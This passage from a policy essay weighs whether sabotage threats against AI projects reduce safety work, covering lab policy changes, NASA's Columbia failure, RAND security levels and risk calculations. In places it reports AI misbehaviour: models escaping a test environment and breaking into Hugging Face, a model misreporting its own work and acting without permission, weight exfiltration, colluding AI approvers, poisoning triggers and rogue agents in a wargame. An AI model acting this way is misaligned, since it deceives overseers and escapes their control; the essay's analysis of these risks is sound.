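The law has now made this kind of lateness riskier. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety report by the time they release a new leading model, and the European Union has its own rules. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices match both. These laws support documentation much more than long tests, because a regulator can check whether a report exists more easily than whether another month of testing would have found something.

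### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer can also reduce its safety work by changing its own rules. Most leading developers have written policies about when to test a model and what to do if it is dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among their shared features.

Some developers' safety policies let them relax their safeguards if rivals have weaker ones. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's policy allows this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Under Google's policy, whether the company adopts some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

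A serious argument for such clauses is that once a rival has released a dangerous system, a careful developer that holds back an equally dangerous one prevents little additional harm and loses its influence. But the clauses also let one careless developer lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI's conditions would be especially hard to apply to a secret foreign project, because nobody could confirm what safeguards it had. Officials would have to guess, and people who feel threatened tend to guess that the other side is less careful than they are.

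Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy several times since introducing it in September 2023. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control the risks. In October 2024 the company extended the maximum gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six, arguing that the shorter gap led to rushed and poorer tests. It also admitted that it had finished one round a few days late. The change relaxed a deadline for safety staff and may have improved the tests.

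The change in May 2025 is harder to defend. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for a stricter level of protection, which it first activated for that model. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic said it was clarifying which threats the standard covered. Critics thought the company had changed a requirement just before it would have had to meet it. If the critics are right, commercial deadlines threaten security more than the table suggests, at least when a written policy blocks a release until security requirements are met.

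In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the change and quotes part of Anthropic's reasoning. The company argued that "if one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The new policy puts more weight on openness, with public risk reports every three to six months. When its main competitor paused in August 2026, Anthropic did not, saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

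The change removed Anthropic's obligation to act on a bad test result. It didn't cancel any tests, since Anthropic had never used the promise to stop training. Removing that obligation may matter more to the backfire argument than the number of weeks spent on testing.

### Columbia and the burden of proof

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report of August 2003 describes how a deadline weakened safety work at NASA without cancelling any of it. The space shuttle Columbia broke up over the southern United States on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, and hot gas entered through the hole when the shuttle returned to the atmosphere. The board found this physical cause and also asked why NASA had not taken the foam seriously while the crew was in orbit.

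NASA was under pressure to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004. The station had run billions of dollars over budget, and the White House and Congress had in effect put the agency on probation. Meeting the date required ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. NASA gave managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch date.

In October 2002, another shuttle had lost a similar piece of foam, which struck one of its booster rockets. Managers could have classified this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have forced them to deal with it before the next flight. Instead they asked for an analysis and let its due date slip until after two more launches, the second of which was Columbia's.

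After the foam hit Columbia, NASA engineers tried three times to get photographs of the wing in orbit, which military cameras might have provided. Managers did not pursue the requests, partly because nobody could show that the pictures were essential. The engineers needed the pictures to show that. They also estimated the damage with a computer model that nobody had checked against pieces of foam nearly as large as the one that hit. The board wrote that the engineers found themselves "having to prove that the situation was unsafe", when NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

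The flight's lead manager was also concerned about how the foam strike would affect the schedule of later missions. In July 2003 the board had a similar piece of foam fired at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 40 centimeters across.

The board blamed the schedule, but also years of tight budgets and a habit of treating foam loss as normal, since foam had come off in more than 80 percent of the flights with usable pictures. NASA had lost foam many times without losing a shuttle, so the managers probably felt that experience supported their judgment.

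NASA still held reviews and meetings and carried out analyses during Columbia's final flight, but people needed more evidence before they could stop or delay something. An auditor who only counted safety procedures would have found most of them in place.

The effect of shortening tests also depends on the burden of proof. If a week of testing has an 11 percent chance of finding a particular fault, and a model is released unless tests find a fault, cutting the tests from six months to one week raises the chance of releasing the faulty model from 5 percent to 89 percent. Under a rule that requires six clean months before release, the same cut prevents the release. Managers in a hurry would have to change the rule itself, which more people are likely to notice.

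In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of this kind on a leading model. Ideally, this documentation would become a "safety case", a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make such arguments as rigorously as those industries do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

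### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 at an obvious commercial cost, which is the strongest evidence that deadlines don't always take priority over safety. In July, its models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI found early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI's safety policy required it to pause development at that level of danger.

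In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to test the security of its research systems and extend its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI held back its largest run until August 28, when the new requirements were in place.

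OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after ending a short pause in the training run for later versions. Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in an essay that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on September 28 that OpenAI had given up plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without permission more often, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The week before, the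 company had again paused training of its most advanced models.

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 after finding a problem in behavioral tests, the kind that the table rates as most exposed to a deadline. It did this while its competitors were still releasing models. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) contrasts the decision with Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

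Several things made it easier for OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The company already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and could compare the new model with it. A model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, so OpenAI's commercial interests partly aligned with its safety staff's concerns. People outside the company were watching closely after a summer of incidents, and AI executives were due at the White House the day after the announcement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so shelving GPT-6.1 delayed the company by only weeks.

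The decision was still real, but the circumstances help explain why OpenAI behaved so differently in 2024 and 2026. By 2026, the faults had already embarrassed the company, and it had a written policy specifying when to stop. Zeff still calls the decision a rare case.

### What a threat of attack would change

A threat of attack would probably protect some of the work that commercial deadlines hurt, most clearly security. Companies have a reason to underspend on security, but a state that expects saboteurs could lose the whole project through a weak lock or a dishonest employee, so it would be much less likely to narrow its security standard before a launch. Monitoring of internal use might benefit too, since a system that records what every employee does with a model can also record what the model does.

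Tests of dangerous capabilities would probably survive as well. A government racing for a military advantage would want to know how well its system can hack, even if nobody there cared about safety.

Other safety work would lose its purpose or its supporters. A secret project has no customers, so it doesn't need a staged public release or a model card. The EU's AI Act exempts systems built only for military or national security purposes, so its documentation requirements would not apply to such a project. Classification would also keep out many outside testers.

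Long-running tests of behavior would be the least protected from cuts. A state afraid of sabotage would still need to test for hidden flaws planted by an enemy, and some of those tests would also find misalignment, because a model that conceals an enemy's instructions may behave much like one that conceals its own aims. But investigators looking for sabotage have reason to stop once they are satisfied that no enemy has tampered with the model, and a model can be misaligned without any tampering.

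A threatened project would also depend heavily on checks that the industry is only starting to develop. Companies have mostly tested their models just before releasing them to the public, but a state could start using its system for weapons research as soon as training ended, or earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development itself and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. It recommends giving them the kind of access employees have, with continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. The heads of leading AI companies have promised to host such evaluators, but a project that feared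 attack would have obvious reasons to refuse them.

The length of a test may matter more than its subject. At the attack risk of 0.05 a month from earlier examples, a project that pauses for two weeks, as OpenAI did, has a 2.3 percent chance of being attacked during that time. The pause is worth that risk if it lowers the accident risk by more than about 2 percentage points, which a pause to fix a known fault could easily do. Six months of watching a model for faults that may not exist would carry a 26 percent chance of attack. A rational developer would therefore keep the short checks that find many faults and give up the long ones that usually find none.

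Abandoning a finished model would be harder. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 because customers could keep using GPT-6. A state relying on its new system to stop an attack might have nothing to fall back on, and building a replacement would leave it exposed for months more. Even if its engineers ran the same tests as OpenAI and got the same bad result, they would need much stronger evidence to persuade anyone to abandon the system.

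## Defenses against sabotage that also make AI safer, and those that do not

Threats of sabotage can make AI safer by pushing a project to improve its security, but how much safer depends on which defenses the project chooses. Protecting a model from theft helps because a stolen model is out of its developer's control, and many of the barriers that stop a thief would also stop a misaligned model from copying itself elsewhere. But a missile shield does not change a model's aims, and a ban on outside testers makes faults harder to find.

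### RAND's five security levels

The usual measure of an AI project's security is the strongest attacker that the project could probably keep from stealing its model weights. This measure comes from RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 specialists, including security staff at leading AI companies.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
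|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by those services | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

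*RAND's categories, simplified. The budgets are upper limits.*

RAND's security levels cover only theft. They leave out attacks that corrupt or disable a model, which a saboteur would attempt, so a missile could still destroy the data center of a project at SL5. But spies and saboteurs often break into networks in the same way, so a higher level usually makes cyber sabotage harder too.

In the spring of 2026 leading developers were at roughly SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Anthropic had some defenses at or near SL4, such as limits on how fast data can leave its network. But it had also suffered three lapses in about two months, none of which took the skills of a foreign intelligence service. A misconfigured publishing system revealed its Mythos Preview model early, and someone accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code product. In April, an unauthorized group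 reportedly got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

In 2025, Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits, which makes their security claims hard to check.

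*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a first set of requirements for SL5, the top security level. Its June 2026 update has 43 requirements, mostly about buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan, and the target is to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Like a bunker, this protection would probably be ready too late for a state that started only when it felt threatened.

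### Barriers that stop both thieves and models

A misaligned model with access to a company's systems is in much the same position as a disloyal employee. Harris and Harris therefore list controlling the AI itself among a developer's security tasks, along with staff vetting and cyber defense.

Limits on copying a model's weights make it harder for a spy to steal them and for the model to send itself out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, fills about two terabytes. If the only line out of the data center carries one megabyte a second, copying the file takes 23 days, which gives guards time to notice. RAND points out that most people who use a model never need to read the full weights, so they can work through an interface that returns answers without exposing the file. A misaligned model could still do harm inside the data center, for example by writing faulty code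 for its successor.

Anthropic also uses binary allowlisting, which lets computers run only approved programs. This blocks a saboteur's malicious software and any unapproved program a model tries to install.

Under two-person approval, nobody can export weights, switch off monitoring or start a large training run alone. If one employee in 100 works for a rival, and the second approver is chosen at random, the chance that both people are disloyal is about one in 10,000. A misaligned AI agent would likewise have to deceive two people. The protection disappears if the second person approves every request without reading it, which is likely when agents make hundreds of requests a day. Another AI could approve requests instead, but it might share the first one's faults or collude with it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns of such collusion where companies use AI to assess the risks of their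 own models. Human approval is probably practical only for a few critical actions.

Checking training data for material planted by an enemy can also reveal material that unintentionally teaches bad behavior. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a hidden trigger. The same year, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to some unrelated questions. A careless developer could have used the same data by accident. Both kinds of problem are easier to trace if the developer knows where each batch of data came from.

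A log of every job on every chip, kept where neither staff nor models can edit it, can expose an employee who secretly trains a model for a rival, or a model that uses spare chips for its own ends. Foreign inspectors could use the same log to check compliance with an agreement, so logging is one of the few defenses that a rival might welcome.

The case for screening insiders is weaker. A spy with access to the weights could also disable a safety test, so vetting helps with both problems. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. But a strict screen would also exclude many people who are honest and hard to replace, including some on safety teams. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a Lawfare podcast, Hendrycks said that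 a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals. He thought Beijing could put pressure on them through relatives in China, though he wasn't calling them spies. He also thought that firing them, or requiring security clearances for everyone, would badly damage the companies.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies list every model they use internally and give the most dangerous ones the strongest protection. Some of these models exist only for safety research, such as versions without safeguards and models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive. Protecting them lets the research continue with less risk of theft.

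### Shielding, secrecy and slower research

Air defenses, guard posts and concrete protect a project only from attackers. So does shielding that keeps spies from reading the faint radio signals computers give off. These measures can help safety indirectly if a lower risk of attack persuades the developer to test for longer. Some could also make an emergency worse. A data center with its own protected power plant is harder for an enemy to switch off from outside, but also for its own government if a model inside stops following instructions.

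*Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that state-proof security would greatly slow safety research, along with other research. If the slowdown cancels out the benefit of a lower attack risk, the project tests for longer without becoming any safer, as in the earlier example of a secretive state takeover.

Excluding outside testers and hiding incidents make AI more dangerous. An enemy who reads that a model obeys instructions hidden in web pages may try to exploit this, but if the developer hides the fault, another laboratory whose model shares it gets no warning. Security researchers compromise on flaws in ordinary software by telling the maker at once and the public after a fixed time, often 90 days. AI developers could report faults in their models the same way and leave out details of their own networks.

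The harm from secrecy also depends on what the project protects. Guarding only the model weights does much less damage to safety work than guarding research ideas just as closely. Ideas are harder to contain than a file of weights, because someone can give them away in a brief conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal them. To protect ideas, a state has to control who talks to whom, which makes faults harder to find because researchers often find them by talking to each other.

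### Telling sabotage from misalignment

Suppose a model in a secret project starts giving false reports about its own work. An enemy may have altered its training data, or its developers may have misaligned it by rewarding the wrong behavior. If the cause is sabotage, the engineers should find the intruder and retrain the model from a clean backup. If it is misalignment, retraining the model the same way will probably bring the fault back, so they need to change the method and warn others who use it. A wrong diagnosis either leaves an intruder in place or may lead the engineers to rebuild the same faulty system with tighter security.

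Training goes wrong often enough to hide an attack. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected problems, mostly hardware faults, interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Hendrycks and colleagues note that because training runs are unpredictable, saboteurs have cover. According to David Sanger's 2012 account in The New York Times, Stuxnet's designers likewise hoped that Iran's engineers would blame bad parts or their own incompetence, and American officials later learned that Iran had fired some people.

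A known sabotage threat is likely to cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a sabotaged model would misbehave in a certain way 60 percent of the time, and an untouched one 20 percent of the time. Officials who initially thought sabotage was 1 percent likely should raise their estimate to about 3 percent when they see the misbehavior. If a rival's threats had led them to start at 40 percent, the same evidence about the model should raise their estimate to 67 percent.

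Mistaking an AI's break-in for a rival government's sabotage could start a conflict. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, no government had ordered them to. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, officials in Beijing would have had good reason to suspect American sabotage.

Engineers can get better evidence about whether a fault came from tampering or from the training method by repeating part of the training at a second site, using a backup and data they have checked. If the fault returns, the method is the more likely cause. If it doesn't, tampering becomes more likely, though chance can also change the result. The test takes time and chips, and it works only if the project kept trustworthy records before anything went wrong.

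### The Robot Insurgency exercise

An exercise at RAND explored how officials might act when they don't know who or what is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in the spring of 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president.

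In the first half, a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and the players did not know who was responsible. In the second half, a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

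Before they knew the answer, the players preferred very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response | Part for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Essential partner |

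The players saw that they could not mobilize against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. They also leaned toward more aggressive responses because they were uncertain about further attacks.

They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening cyber defenses for critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centers that might be compromised. They also wanted a way to find out quickly who owned an AI agent and whether an attack was deliberate. They thought a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI would help.

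This was a discussion among people advising an American president, and analysts filled 33 of the 50 seats, so it can't show what a real government would do or whether Chinese officials would reason the same way. It is still useful to know that the three responses are incompatible, because any government in that position would face the same problem. A state threatened with sabotage has a leading suspect before anything goes wrong, and that suspect may be the country whose help it needs most against a rogue AI.

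*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which supports MAIM, argues that the risk of sabotage can deter a project whether or not anyone can trace the attack. That may be true, but after an attack the targeted state still has to know what went wrong before it can choose a response.

### Staying vulnerable or riding out the danger

People who favor sabotage threats also have a reason to oppose the security that the threats might encourage. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable" to each other, and the MAIM paper likewise opposes fortified data centers. If a rival hardened its project and refused openness and negotiation, they would treat this as confirmation of its belligerent intentions. A laboratory that tightened security mainly to contain its own models could therefore alarm a rival.

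Delaney lists the policies that follow from each view but does not choose between them. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might decide not to pursue SL5, because weaker security lets rivals see how far a project has come and makes their cyberattacks more effective, so they have less need for missiles. Someone who prefers the race would harden data centers in advance and invest in training across many sites. The case against SL5 is logical but incomplete, because a network open enough for a rival to stop a dangerous system may also let that system escape.

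Frelinger and Mueller take nearly the opposite approach in their AGI Rideout strategy. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means surviving a first strike with enough weapons left to retaliate. Submarines and protected missile silos helped the superpowers do this during the Cold War, which gave them less reason to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller worry about an all-out race in which each state believes the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem hard to cripple and to prepare for a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

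In the earlier model, a developer that faces a 0.05 monthly risk of attack, and the same monthly risk that a rival finishes first, does two months of safety work. If resilience halved its loss from either event, it would do about 4.6 months. That gain depends on leaders believing that their country could tolerate finishing second. Resilience also does little to make the rival's system safer, and a country that could withstand Chinese AI weapons might still be harmed by a Chinese AI accident. Michael Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, which might also reduce the rival's haste.

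Some kinds of resilience would help regardless of who attacked. The Robot Insurgency players asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, which would be useful after an attack by China or by a rogue AI.

### Security against terrorists but not against superpowers

Hendrycks wants to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists and other rogue actors, but he said on the Lawfare podcast that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, hurt American competitiveness and make the world less stable. He thought a Chinese agency could read most of what the laboratories write by exploiting a single unknown flaw in the messaging service Slack. His model for stability is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory.

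On RAND's scale, the middle position means stopping at SL3 or SL4. This is possible for now because developers are already near SL3, but AI is making attackers with few resources stronger. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo), by the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, warns that this trend will grow. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. If a small group with a good model can do what once took an intelligence service 100 people and a year, SL3 will no longer keep it out. A developer would then have to move toward SL5 just to stop terrorists, which would also shut out more government spies.

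A developer also cannot reserve a weakness for one government. In April 2017, hackers published attack software that the NSA had developed for its own use. A month later, criminals or foreign agents had built it into WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Similarly, anyone who finds a flaw that lets Chinese intelligence into an American laboratory can use it too.

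The AI system itself is the hardest threat to plan for. If it can hack as well as a foreign intelligence service, it could probably get past any barrier too weak to stop that service, and it starts inside the defenses. Security designed only to stop terrorists might contain today's models but fail to contain the kind of system that MAIM is meant to prevent.

The middle position is more practical for physical attacks. Terrorists rarely have cruise missiles, so a project could lock down its weights and networks against everyone while its buildings stayed exposed to a major power. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) suggests that part of this is already possible. It describes SL5 sites that engineers could build with proven technology to run finished models. The sites would have fixed software, few outside connections, and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction.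 Training a new model involves frequent changes to software and data, so the design is a poor fit for the unfinished projects that a rival would most want to stop.

Such a site would also rule out the mildest kinds of sabotage. A rival that feared the project but could not get in through its network might turn to bombs or missiles, and Delaney argues against SL5 because of this danger. Inspections could replace some of the spying, because they would show the rival how far the project had come without leaving a security gap that thieves could use. But they would not let the rival stop the project unless both governments had agreed beforehand on how to shut it down.

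## Whether sabotage threats raise or lower the total risk of catastrophe

A threat that makes each AI project less safe can still make the world safer if it stops enough projects. The fourth premise of the backfire argument is that the threat doesn't make the world safer. Testing this premise means adding up the effects that raise the risk of catastrophe and those that lower it.

| Effect of the threat | Total risk | What its size depends on |
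|---|---|---|
| States give up projects, or attacks stop them | Falls | Whether the target believes the threat and can rebuild |
| Delay gives alignment researchers more time | Falls | Whether developers use the time for safety |
| Each project does less safety work | Rises | How frightened the target is, and how quickly its safety work pays off |
| The threatening state hurries as well | Rises | Whether it is building its own system and fears a counterattack |
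| Dispersal makes models easier to steal | Rises | The number of copies and how well each site guards them |
| An attack starts a war | Rises | How the target retaliates |

Nobody has measured any of these. The model used earlier covers stopped projects and lost safety work, so the sum can start there.

### Why a middling threat does the most harm

An accident happens only if the project finishes and the finished system then fails. The chance of both is

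e^(−h(b + s)) × a,

where *b* and *s* are the months of building and of safety work. Suppose building takes 24 months and the developer chooses its safety work as before.

| Attack risk per month | Chance the project finishes | Accident risk if it finishes | Total accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.03 | 40% | 13% | 5.2% |
| 0.05 | 24% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 0.10 | 7% | 33% | 2.5% |

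*Invented figures, with b = 24, k = 0.2, a0 = 0.5 and L = 0.*

Raising the attack risk from 0.01 to 0.03 nearly triples the accident risk that the developer accepts, but the project still finishes 40 percent of the time, so the total risk rises by more than half. Raising the attack risk from 0.05 to 0.10 increases the accepted risk by two-thirds but cuts the chance of finishing by more than two-thirds, so the total roughly halves. The total eventually falls because the chance of finishing can drop almost to zero, while the accepted risk can never exceed the 50 percent that the developer starts with. With these numbers, the total peaks at an attack risk of about 0.033. A moderate threat is the most dangerous because it makes the developer hurry without stopping the project very often.

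A strong threat looks good here mainly because building takes two years, which gives the attacker plenty of time. If automated AI research cut the building time to six months, the total risk of catastrophe would be 4.0 percent at an attack risk of 0.01, 12 percent at 0.05 and 15 percent at 0.10. A stronger threat would then do more harm, at least over that range.

These figures assume that the target starts the project regardless of the threat. Supporters of deterrence expect some states not to start, or to stop early. If a threat raises the attack risk from 0.01 to 0.03, it has to make the target give up about 36 percent of the time just to bring the total risk back to 3.3 percent.

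The figures also assume that the developer knows the true risk of attack. If the true risk is 0.01 but the developer believes it is 0.05, the developer tests for only 4.6 months and usually finishes the project, and the total accident risk is 15 percent. If the true risk is 0.05 but the developer believes it is 0.01, the total accident risk is 0.8 percent, because the developer works carefully on a project that probably won't survive.

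In this model, a frightening bluff is far more dangerous than secret sabotage. A state that bluffs must persuade the target to abandon its project at least 78 percent of the time to avoid raising the total risk of catastrophe. This result is awkward for MAIM, whose proponents hope that the threat alone might be enough.

### War, rebuilding and the threatener's own project

Accounting for war changes the result most for strong threats, because they involve the most attacks. The table below shows what happens if one attack in 20 starts a war as bad as an AI catastrophe. The last column leaves out war and instead assumes that four-fifths of the project's value survives each attack and that the state always rebuilds and eventually finishes.

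| Attack risk per month | Accidents only | Accidents and war | Accidents, if the state always rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | 5.2% | 8.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.10 | 2.5% | 7.1% | 9.1% |

*Invented figures, on the same assumptions as the previous table except where stated.*

When war is included, the strongest threat is no longer safer than the weakest. It loses its advantage if more than about 1.4 percent of attacks lead to such a war. Few analysts would be confident that the risk is lower than that for a missile strike on American or Chinese soil, though many would say it is for a cyberattack.

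Rebuilding also removes the benefit of strong threats, but for a different reason. If the project always finishes eventually, attacks prevent no accidents and only affect the developer's patience. A developer that expects to recover from attacks fears them less. The total risk is therefore only 1.0 percent at the lowest attack risk, but it rises with every increase in the threat.

In the model, the accident risk that a developer accepts does not depend on how dangerous the system is when building ends. This suggests a limit to one possible defense of sabotage, that the years lost to rebuilding are valuable because alignment researchers elsewhere keep working. Suppose their research halves the danger at the end of building, from 50 to 25 percent. At an attack risk of 0.05, the developer still accepts a 20 percent accident risk, but reaches it after 1.1 months of testing instead of 4.6.

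Research that makes testing more productive helps more. If such research doubled *k* to 0.4, the same developer would accept an 11 percent risk. Delay therefore helps most if researchers use it to invent better ways of finding and fixing faults.

The largest omission so far is the threatener's own project. If one AI power destroys another's project, the attacker's system may be built instead. Suppose the threatener has a 5 percent chance each month of finishing first, always finishes if it destroys the target's project, and builds a system with a 20 percent accident risk. Without a threat, the chance that whichever system comes first causes an accident is 20 percent. With an attack risk of 0.05, it is 21 percent. The increase is small because, although the threat makes the target's system more dangerous, that system rarely gets finished and the threatener's is nearly always built instead.

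On these assumptions, the threat lowers the total risk only if the threatener's own system has an accident risk below about 14 percent. Officials in Washington and Beijing would each probably say that their project was the more careful one, and at least one side would be wrong. A threatener that expects a counterattack, such as the one Hu Xijin called for, may also rush its own project. If rushing raised its accident risk from 20 to 25 percent, the total risk would be about 26 percent.

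Theft adds less to the total risk, unless the stolen model is very dangerous. If dispersal makes a theft 5 percentage points more likely, and a stolen model has a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk rises by one percentage point. That is still nearly a third of the total risk for the weakest threat.

### Delaney's odds that sabotage would slow the race

The calculation leaves a great deal resting on how often a threat makes a state back down. The most explicit estimate comes from Delaney, who breaks the case for MAIM into three claims, with China as the threatener and the United States as the target:

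- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If China does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent once each is conditioned on the one before, but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

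Each number is a judgment with serious arguments on both sides. For the 70 percent figure, China would have good reason for alarm whether or not the United States kept control of its system. But Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that current methods lead to superintelligence, so the Chinese government might not see the danger in time.

On China's willingness to act, Delaney thinks Beijing would not trust an American promise to leave its government alone, because nothing would bind the United States after it had won. One suggested remedy is to give American AI systems a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments. China might also hold back because it expected to copy or steal the technology soon enough. American voters would presumably prefer a settlement to nuclear war, but leaders might think giving in looked weak, or dismiss the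 threat because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

The other 75 percent matters as much for the total risk. If China attacks only when it fears domination, Delaney's figures imply a 58 percent chance that it never makes an attack serious enough to delay American AI by six months, and a 17 percent chance that it makes one and the United States refuses to back down.

Suppose that an American race without any threat carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that a negotiated slowdown would cut this to 8 percent. A 25 percent chance of the slowdown would then lower the total risk by 3 percentage points. War and haste would cancel that gain if they added 18 points to the risk in the cases where the United States fights on. The gain would also be cancelled if American developers hurried because they feared an attack, and this added about 5 points of accident risk in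 the 58 percent of cases where China never attacks seriously. Delaney's estimates don't include this last effect, which is the one the backfire argument is about.

Delaney asks readers to compare an escalation to nuclear war, a joint slowdown and an unopposed American race, and does not claim that 25 percent settles whether MAIM is desirable. Someone could accept some risk of war to get a long pause if they think alignment is nearly impossible without one, but would see little reason to if they expect alignment to be fairly easy.

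### How likely preventive war is

Burdette and Demelash come closest to estimating the risk of war. They work through three scenarios and judge preventive war over AGI unlikely, but don't give a number. A revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers to "preventive attacks" instead of preventive wars and says they are more likely to protect a monopoly than to prevent one.

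The change of wording is useful because an attack need not become a war. But even a low probability of war can matter, because the threshold in the example is 1.4 percent of attacks. And if monopolists are the most likely attackers, much of the war risk comes after someone has finished a project, when the threat meant to stop it has already failed.

The newsletter Import AI interprets the study as showing that AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, and calls this a trap for anyone advising governments. Leaders who learn how powerful AI could become may take more care with their own systems, but they may also become more willing to attack someone else's.

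### What the RAND games assume about safety

In Root's game, the United States and China sabotage each other when they play once, but the game becomes less stable as it becomes more realistic. Root added "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, then repeated play, then the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition, even repeated play, strengthened the incentive to compete. Cooperation became possible only when Root included shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

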